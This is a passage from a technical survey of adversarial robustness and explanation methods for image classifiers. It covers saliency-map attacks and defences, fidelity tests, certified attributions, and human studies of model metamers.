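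Adversarial training raised the faithfulness score for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and slightly for plain gradients on CIFAR-10. The other three scores stayed the same or fell by 0.01. Faithfulness therefore improved less consistently than sparsity. Comparing scores between networks is also risky, because almost any map will score well on a network that loses confidence whenever any pixels are removed.

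Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used a test that avoids this problem. They made two versions of a dataset, one keeping only the pixels with the largest gradients and the other only those with the smallest, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the network trained on the largest-gradient pixels should be more accurate. This held for gradients from adversarially trained networks, but often failed for gradients from ordinary ones.

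The test shows which pixels are useful to a new network, which is only indirect evidence about the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built pictures with a handwritten digit in one half, chosen at random, and an uninformative pattern in the other. Ordinary networks had large gradients in both halves, while robust networks had large gradients mostly on the digit. They suggest that this happens because of leakage between examples. Since the digit can appear in either half, an ordinary network stays sensitive to both, even though one half of each picture contains nothing useful. They proved a version of this for a simplified dataset and networks with one hidden layer.

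In both ordinary and robust networks, a plain gradient always correctly describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. But people usually want to know other things, such as whether the network would still classify an image as a cow if the grass were removed. The results of Shah and colleagues suggest that gradients are a better guide to such questions in robust networks than in ordinary ones.

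### Training for clearer gradients

If robustness makes gradients clearer, training a network to have clear gradients might make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by giving each training image a target map. They minimised

$$L(x,y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(J(x),\,I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|J(x)\| ,$$

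where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $J(x)$ the gradient of the correct class's score and $I(x)$ the target map. The second term turns the gradient towards the target, and the third keeps the gradient small.

The best target maps came from SmoothGrad applied to an adversarially trained network. As controls, Noack and colleagues used maps from an ordinary network and maps with randomly scrambled pixels. They also trained a network without target maps but with a penalty on the size of its gradients. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD attacks.

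| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$, 80/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Small gradients, no target | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
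| Adversarial | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Much of the robustness came from keeping gradients small, since even scrambled targets gave 58% under the $\ell_2$ attack. The robust network's maps added further robustness, especially against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the target maps. More scrambling made the networks less robust even though their gradients became smaller, so gradient size cannot explain the drop in robustness.

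It is less clear that the maps helped because people could understand them. They came from a robust network and may have helped only by passing on information about which pixels it had learned to ignore. Noack and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than the same network's plain gradients. But on CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network did no better than scrambled ones, which suggests that the network a map came from mattered more than the smoothing.

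Ganz and colleagues used no robust networks. For every training image $x$ and every class, they trained the network so that the gradient of the class's score pointed in a chosen direction. In the simplest versions, the direction was $r-x$, where $r$ was one image from the class, the average of all the class's images, or the image in the class most similar to $x$. In the most elaborate version, a diffusion model supplied the direction that would make the image more typical of the class. None of these networks was trained on perturbed images. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

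| Direction or training method | No attack | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one picture | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the most similar picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| From a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
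| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

In a vision transformer trained from scratch, the diffusion method beat $\ell_2$ adversarial training by 61% to 43% under the $\ell_2$ attack. It also won by 66% to 46% on STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures. Adding the method to adversarial training brought small gains. Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients imply robustness, and strengthening the alignment term did make the changes more recognisable and the networks more robust.

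The robustness might have a simpler source. If a class score's gradient points from every image $x$ towards a fixed picture $r$, the score can depend only on the distance between $x$ and $r$. Such a score changes smoothly, and a small perturbation can hardly affect it. The same would hold if $r$ were a pattern of static. A gradient can therefore give robustness without meaning anything to a person, although real networks match these directions only approximately and only at the training images. Repeating the experiment with static in place of the pictures would help separate the two explanations.

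Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained for stable maps instead of clear ones. They used maps $I(x,c)$ whose entries add up to the score $f_c(x)$ for class $c$. Suppose an attack changes the answer from $y$ to $y'$ by replacing $x$ with $x'$. They proved that

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big) .$$

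Suppose a picture scores 8 for "cow" and 2 for "horse". An attack that makes the network answer "horse" must close the gap of 6 between the two scores. Each score is the sum of the entries in its map, so those entries must change by at least as much in total as the score does. The two maps must therefore change by at least 6 combined, or 3 on average.

A perturbation must change a network's explanation maps by some minimum amount to change its classification, so a network whose maps cannot change that much under the allowed perturbations is safe from them. Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to limit the change in the maps, without training them to classify adversarial examples correctly. They report that the networks classified robustly and outperformed existing adversarial training methods mainly against large perturbations. The proof does not depend on how the maps look, so a stable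 map that resembled static would protect the network equally well.

### Training for both at once

Two methods from 2026 combine adversarial training with a target for the explanations. One of them, *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), penalises a network if an attack changes its output or its Grad-CAM map. A further penalty, the guidance term, pulls the map towards a reference map of the image regions the network should use. The paper uses a greyscale copy of the picture as the reference to avoid paying people to mark the objects.

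Tests of the method used a ResNet-50 on eight image sets, four of them from wildlife cameras at different locations. The table shows accuracy on four of the eight sets under PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. SUN09 and LabelMe contain everyday objects.

| Training | SUN09 | LabelMe | Camera location 38 | Camera location 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.04% | 4.24% | 9.82% | 3.61% |
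| Without the adversarial term | 7.42% | 11.32% | 36.22% | 4.35% |
| Without the guidance term | 55.23% | 55.66% | 54.33% | 42.82% |
| Full method | 52.19% | 55.66% | 54.52% | 42.40% |

Nearly all the robustness came from the adversarial term. Guidance without that term helped at location 38, but that version was also trained on blended images, so the gain may not have come from the guidance.

Chen and colleagues argue that guidance is worth including because it improves the explanations, but their results support this only weakly. They measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the highlighted region, and how far it fell when they kept only that region. The full method did better than the version without guidance on the removal test for four of the eight image sets and worse for the other four. On the second test, it did worse for six of the eight.

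The greyscale reference may be part of the reason. It gives high values to bright areas, so for a black dog on a white floor it marks the floor rather than the dog. When Chen and colleagues used human-labelled references instead, a network trained on one source of pictures did better on others. Its accuracy on VOC2007, for example, rose from 47% to 57%.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would change the model's answer, such as how much less debt a rejected applicant would need to get a loan. Here, a counterfactual is plausible if the changed input resembles real examples of the new class, whether or not people find the explanation convincing.

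One method generates counterfactuals during training. It raises the network's score for real examples of the target class and lowers it for the counterfactuals, until the two become hard to tell apart. It also reuses unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original input, as adversarial examples.

On nine small datasets, most of them tables of numbers, the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples fell by 16%. It fell by 59% for an artificial dataset of concentric circles, about 10% for three of the four real tables and 6% for handwritten digits. The fourth table, of census data, showed no significant change in distance, but the share of searches that found a valid counterfactual fell from 99% to 68%. Altmeyer and colleagues expected some loss because the method removes easy but implausible counterfactuals.

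The networks were also much more robust than ordinary ones. Training with the counterfactual term improved robustness even without the adversarial loss. This supports the idea that better explanations can bring robustness, but the network also learns from this term what real examples of each class look like. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that earlier methods with a similar aim had also made networks more robust.

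### Truer maps or more plausible ones

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students saw maps from all three networks for each picture, in random order, without knowing which network had produced them. They rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of it.

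| Network | Enough information | Trust | Preferred side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and the adversarial ones "sharper but incomplete". They praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better.

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point. On the same two datasets, the faithfulness score for these maps fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. The maps became much more convincing, but at best slightly more faithful by this measure. Shah and colleagues' results, which do not depend on how the maps look, give a better reason to think that robust networks have truer gradients. The students' ratings cannot show whether the maps are faithful, because nobody asked the students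 to predict what the networks would do if part of a picture changed.

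## Attacks on explanations

The stability tests on robust networks mostly added random noise to a picture, but an attacker can search for a much more harmful change. One kind of attack changes the input to alter the explanation without changing the answer. A doctor might then see the right diagnosis beside a scan with the wrong tissue highlighted. Another kind changes both the explanation and the answer, making it unclear whether the explanation still describes what the network is doing. Someone who controls the model can also alter it so that it looks acceptable under a given explanation method. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) lists this threat alongside attacks on the input.

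### A correct map can jump

An attack can move an explanation without the explanation ever being wrong. Take a function of two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$$

The gradient for $x_1$ is always 1, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $\cos(100\,x_2)$. At $x_2=0$ both are 1, so a saliency map shows the two inputs as equally important. Moving $x_2$ to 0.0157 raises the output by only 0.01, but the gradient for $x_2$ drops from 1 to 0, and the map now attributes the output entirely to $x_1$. The attacker can also cancel the change in the output by lowering $x_1$ by 0.01.

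Both maps are correct. Near $x_2=0$, a tiny increase in $x_2$ raises the output as fast as the same increase in $x_1$, but near $x_2=0.0157$ it has almost no effect. The map changes abruptly because the function bends sharply, so an unstable map can still be faithful to the function. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) make this point about their own attacks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They view the saliency map as a correct measure of the network's sensitivity at both inputs and attribute the fragility to the network.

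That defence is sound but narrow. The gradient at $x_2=0$ is a poor guide to how much $x_2$ matters overall, because $x_2$ can never change this output by more than 0.02.

### Moving the map in real networks

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. Their method resembles PGD, except that each step changes the map as much as possible instead of raising the loss:

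$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with the predicted class unchanged}$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map and $D$ measures how much it has changed. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the network still predicted "trailer truck" after the map had shifted to a cloud above the truck.

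ReLU networks are piecewise linear, which makes the attack difficult to compute. The gradient is constant within each piece, so the attacker can't use it to find which changes to the image would alter the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the attack on a copy of the network with smooth activations, then checked that the altered image also worked against the original network.

The attacks targeted plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. Random noise that changed each pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Attacks limited to changes of the same size did far more damage. This measure is harsh, because the noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly unchanged. A pixel counts as lost when a neighbour replaces it in the top 1,000, even if a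 person would hardly notice the difference.

Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, and the two-input function suggests why. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of $0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.01, so an attacker can change it only slightly. Real networks do not split into separate terms as this function does, and the attack still worked on them.

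Explanations by example were fragile too. Influence functions estimate which training pictures mattered most for an answer. After an attack with a budget of 8 on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures remained in the top five. The network classified one altered sunflower as a sunflower with even more confidence than before, but the training pictures offered as the explanation were now pink and red roses.

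Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They adjusted a picture $x_{\text{adv}}$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. A picture of a dog could get the map of a cat, or a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Every picture kept its class, and the output typically changed by about 0.001.

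Guided Backpropagation was one of the six methods. A small change to the picture could substantially change its maps, even though scrambling a network's weights had not. A map can therefore be both easy to manipulate and unfaithful to the network, so its fragility is not evidence that it tracks the network closely.

### The role of curvature

For a small change $\delta$, the gradient of a score $S$ changes by about

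$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In the two-input example its only nonzero entry reaches 100 in size, which is why a step of 0.0157 was enough.

Ghorbani and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer model like that of Bhusal and colleagues, $S=g(w^\top x)$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each pixel's score, relative to its old value, by

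$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)} .$$

As with attacks on predictions, the damage grows with the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, so larger images tend to be more vulnerable. In this small network, the same change to the input alters both the map and the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that changes the map can be perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction, as Ghorbani and colleagues found by measuring the angle between them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A network could therefore resist attacks on its predictions while its maps can still be attacked.

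Dombrowski and colleagues turned the link with curvature into a bound. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who keeps the output fixed has to move along it, so the direction of the gradient can change only as fast as the surface turns. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

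$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\;d_g(p,p_0)\ \le\ \beta\,C\;d_g(p,p_0) .$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem applies to networks with softplus activations, provided the gradient stays above some minimum length. Softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, is a rounded version of ReLU that gets sharper as $\beta$ grows.

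The attack on $f$ provides a check on the bound. Raising $x_2$ to 0.0157 while lowering $x_1$ to keep the output constant traces a curve of length 0.019, with a curvature of up to 100. The bound therefore allows the scaled gradient to change by up to 1.9. The gradient moves from $(0.71,\,0.71)$ to $(1,\,0)$, a change of 0.77.

For a true ReLU, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. For a deep softplus network, the bound is probably too loose to certify much, since the proof multiplies the sizes of the weights in all the layers. The distance is also measured along a surface that may be folded, so two pictures that look the same can be far apart. The theorem is most useful for suggesting a remedy, which is to lower $\beta$.

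### When the answer moves too

When an attack changes the network's answer, a faithful explanation map should usually change too. For some maps, Boopathy and colleagues' inequality requires it. Most stability tests cannot check this because they discard altered inputs that change the answer.

One test does use changed answers. It takes the set $S$ of pixels that an explanation ranks highest and looks for the smallest change, confined to those pixels, that makes the network switch class:

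$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0\ \text{ for } i\notin S$$

If an explanation has found the pixels that matter, a small change to them should be enough to change the network's output. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the result of this test depends heavily on how easy the network is to attack. Scores in their experiments differed greatly between well-trained and poorly trained networks. They also point out that one of the explanation methods usually included in such comparisons was designed to do well on this measure.

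The first objection matters less if one compares several explanations of a single network. But the test evaluates the map for the original picture, not a map recomputed after the attack, so it only partly addresses the question about the second kind of attack.

### Blaming the map or blaming the network

Kiourti and colleagues object more broadly to the first kind of attack. The usual tests find inputs that look alike to a person and lower an explanation's score if it differs between them, but the network may treat those inputs differently. For one picture, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made their network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. In such cases, the tests penalize the explanation for a change in the model's behavior.

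Their alternative counts an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if the score $F_y$ for the predicted class is also similar:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

A new measure of how sensitive explanation methods are uses a small image generator, trained separately for each picture, to produce test inputs, then averages the distance between the explanation maps. The measure was tested on a good and a poor network for each of three datasets, with the poor network's training stopped after one or two passes through the data. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the poor one. The new measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order on both networks.

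They read this consistency as a sign that the measure captures the method and not the network. There are two reasons to doubt that. First, a network can produce equal outputs in different ways. In the two-input example, the points $(0,\,0)$ and $(-0.01,\,0.0157)$ give exactly the same output but have different, correct gradients, and the new measure would still count the difference as a fault of the gradient. Second, the measure compares unscaled maps, so a method that halved all its scores would look twice as stable. A consistent ranking could therefore reflect differences in scale between methods rather than in quality.

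They also found that SmoothGrad came second for stability but last for fidelity, which they measured by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the drop in the output matched those pixels' scores. Integrated Gradients was less stable than SmoothGrad but more faithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. That may hold as a rule of thumb, but SmoothGrad is a counterexample, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training with explanation targets, reports another. One method it tested made networks more robust to a change in a shortcut but lowered the fidelity score of their explanations.

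Whether smoothing makes the explanation less faithful depends on the size of the input change. Suppose SmoothGrad averages the gradient of $f$ over noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. At $x_2=0$, smoothing lowers the score for $x_2$ from 1 to about 0.01. Raising $x_2$ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.001, as the plain gradient predicts, but the smoothed score is far too low. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.005. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.1, and the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.001, which is much closer.

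Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this kind of dependence as unavoidable. They trace disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input a method uses and the perturbations it considers. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also describe a result by Yeh and colleagues that, under certain conditions, smoothing can make a map less sensitive without making it less faithful. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, which would make results easier to compare but cannot settle which choice is right.

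A single overall score can hide problems with an explanation. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) averages a robustness score and a fidelity score into a "Trust Score" and tests it on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, using random noise rather than attacks. For one model, the explainer sometimes gave every feature a score of zero. After a numerical fix, this pairing of model and explainer had the highest robustness score of all, 0.978.

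The fidelity half has a more basic fault. Its formula is

$$1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x\text{ without the top features})|}{|f(x)|} ,$$

which is close to 1 when removing the supposedly important features barely changes the prediction. The paper interprets values near 1 the other way round. It takes a score of 0.984 to mean that three features were "genuinely important" to a network, when by this formula removing them moved the prediction by less than 2%. The Trust Score therefore rewards explanations for pointing at features that do not matter.

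### How the erasure test changes the result

Even with the right formula, a fidelity score depends on how one removes parts of an image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the network's confidence curve, where a smaller area means a more faithful map. They either filled the removed patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or made the transformer ignore them.

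| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best explanation was hardly better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. When the network ignored the patches, all three explanations were clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues think that black patches make the scan so unlike the training data that the network's confidence collapses regardless of which patches are blacked out first. The network was only 57% accurate and was tested on a single task, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere, but the effect of the masking probably will.

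Claims that a defence improves fidelity are hard to assess because the defended network may simply be less affected by the black patches used for masking. Its score would then change even if its maps were no more faithful. A fair comparison would need the same masking for the defended and undefended networks, and a random ranking for each as a baseline.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that anyone who reports a faithfulness score must justify the comparison behind it, and that the justification can come from the setting where the explanation is used. For example, when a lender sends a notice refusing credit, legal rules on disclosure affect what the explanation has to get right. In medical regulation, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) that developers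 report consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness separately.

### Smoothing and training as defences

Dombrowski and colleagues defend the maps without changing the trained network. They replace every ReLU with a softplus with $\beta$ around 1 when computing the map, which limits the curvature. Lowering $\beta$ restored something close to the original map on pictures that an attacker had already altered. They also tested attacks that targeted the smoothed map directly, and these were much less successful than attacks on the unsmoothed map. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation.

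Dombrowski and colleagues judged their defence by how closely the maps resembled the original map and the attacker's target, which measures the maps' stability but not their fidelity to the network. The smoothed maps also explain a network slightly different from the one that gave the answer. They noticed that as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps look more like those of other methods, including Guided Backpropagation. The smoothed maps should therefore be put through the weight-scrambling test that Guided Backpropagation failed.

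Other defences change the training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compares several of these defences under one attack on ImageNette. They scaled each attribution map to length 1 and measured its sensitivity, which is how far the attack could move it. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to turning the map by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

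| Defence | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
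| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

In the third row, swapping the activations after training made the ResNet-50's maps perfectly stable but reduced its ten-class accuracy to chance. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on one measure.

Adversarial training constrains the map only indirectly. It cut the ResNet-50's sensitivity by about two-thirds, less than the gradient penalty or the high learning rate did. The penalty is called explicit curvature regularisation, but it adds the squared size of the input gradient to the loss. It made training take about four times as long.

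Using a high learning rate takes no extra computation. Training with large random steps tends to leave sharp minima of the loss and settle in flatter ones, where the outputs change less as the weights change. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this flatness extends to the inputs, so the input gradient also changes more slowly as the input changes. On a small network for handwritten digits, they checked one key assumption, that a kind of signal-to-noise ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises.

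These figures may overstate how well the defences work. The attack on gradient maps took only ten steps, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 and Dombrowski and colleagues usually used 500 or more. The results also varied widely around the averages. The evaluation covered sensitivity, accuracy, training time and ease of use, but not whether the steadier maps were more faithful.

The benefit often did not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how much the network draws on each patch. A step called softmax normalises these weights so that they add up to 1. The more attention can concentrate on one patch, the more of it an attacker may be able to shift to another. High learning rates allow more concentration and so can make these maps less stable. Removing this normalisation restored the gains, though the result depended strongly on the choice of activation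 function. Forcing attention to stay even would also make the maps stable, but they would be blurred and show very little.

Attribution regularisation, which includes Boopathy and colleagues' method, trains against the problem directly by penalising changes in the attribution map. Kiourti and colleagues point out that some of these penalties come from the same attacks later used for testing, so good results may partly reflect training on those attacks. Like the curvature bound, the inequality behind Boopathy and colleagues' method concerns stability, not fidelity.

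### Guarantees for a map

All of these defences could fail against a better attack, and certified methods try to rule that out. Randomised smoothing can certify attribution maps as well as classifiers. Earlier certificates, such as the one in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), limit how much the map as a whole can change, while Anani and colleagues certify individual pixels.

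They compute the map for 100 noisy copies of a picture and mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels in each. If they can be confident that a pixel falls on the same side of the line in more than a share $\tau$ of all noisy copies, it gets a certificate, and otherwise the method abstains. A certified pixel keeps its mark under any change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.10.

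That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 12, roughly 120 times the radius. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed map, not to the original.

Anani and colleagues tried to certify 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 pictures. They could certify almost nothing for pixel-level plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and averages the effect on the output, did best. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, came second.

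They also measured fidelity by deleting certified pixels and measuring how a ResNet-18's confidence changed. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation again did well. But this test used ordinary images, and the certificate does not cover its result. Within the radius, the marked pixels stay the same, but what the network's answer depends on may change.

When computed at the network's last spatial layer, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. They therefore received more stability certificates than any other method at that layer, even though their maps contained no useful information about the picture. In a mosaic of four photographs, the maps marked the right one no more often than chance. Deleting the marked pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence, which gave the methods a good fidelity score, but this was probably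 because the grid of holes disrupted the picture.

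## Experiments with human observers

Much of the evidence that robust networks use features people recognise comes from researchers inspecting their own images. Other groups have shown such images to participants and recorded their answers. People recognise much more in images from adversarially trained networks than in images from ordinary ones. But on images chosen to expose disagreements, the best robust networks matched people far less often than people matched each other.

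### Images a network treats as the same

Two lights can contain different wavelengths and look the same colour. Vision scientists call such lights metamers, and Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted the pixels of an image until its activations matched those of a photograph, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they rebuilt training images. But they always started from random noise, and they matched the activations at many stages of a network. The resulting image, called a model metamer, gets the same label from the network as the photograph. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random photographs match each other.

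If a person sees a dog in the photograph and static in its metamer, the network is ignoring differences that matter to people. Passing the test proves less, because a model that simply copied its input would produce metamers identical to the photographs and so would pass.

It wasn't obvious in advance that adversarial training would help with unrecognisable metamers. The training deals with images that look unchanged to people but get a new label from the network. Unrecognisable metamers are the opposite case, because the network's response stays the same while a person's changes. A network could become insensitive to every change that people ignore and still be insensitive to many others that people would notice.

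In each experiment, about 20 people looked at photographs and metamers and sorted each into one of 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks looked much like the photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell stage by stage, and by the last stages it was close to the roughly 6% expected from guessing. This happened in all ten ordinary networks in the main experiments and in networks trained without labels. Training on stylized images, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not help.

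Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks were significantly easier to recognise than those from ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues also favoured smooth images while making metamers for an ordinary network. These metamers were easier to recognise than the network's usual ones, but not as easy as those from an adversarially trained network, so removing pixel noise accounts for only part of the gain from adversarial training.

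Late-stage metamers from every network, including the robust ones, were harder to recognise than photographs. Asking people to choose between 16 categories also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because a person can guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

### More robust does not mean more recognisable

Robustness alone does not seem to explain why some networks' metamers are more recognisable than others'. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. That sample is too small to rule out a modest link, but it shows that robust accuracy is a poor guide to which robust networks have recognisable metamers.

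A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet supports the same conclusion. One version blurs its activations before each reduction in resolution, which stops fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the blurring version's metamers much more often.

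Feather and colleagues found a better predictor of human recognition by showing each network's metamers to other networks. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Ordinary networks therefore seem to ignore differences that matter both to people and to other networks doing the same task. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily, which suggests that the training removes some of the quirks specific to each network.

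If so, making a metamer for several networks at once should also remove them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching between networks every ten steps as they adjusted the image. Groups of convolutional networks, robust or not, produced natural-looking late-stage metamers that other networks could recognise. Groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise, so a natural appearance is evidently not enough to show that the right content survived. Lukas and colleagues judged the images with networks and image-quality measures, so their results still need checking with people.

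### Pushing an image as far as the network allows

A metamer has to match thousands of activations, which keeps it fairly close to the original as far as the network is concerned. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for images much further away. They chose a single output unit, such as the one for "cup", and searched for an image that kept this unit active while differing as much as possible from a reference image at an earlier stage. If $a_k(x)$ stands for the activations at that stage and $u(x)$ for the output unit, the search tries to achieve two things at once:

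$$\text{maximise } \|a_k(x)-a_k(x_{\text{ref}})\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{minimise } |u(x)-u(x_{\text{ref}})| .$$

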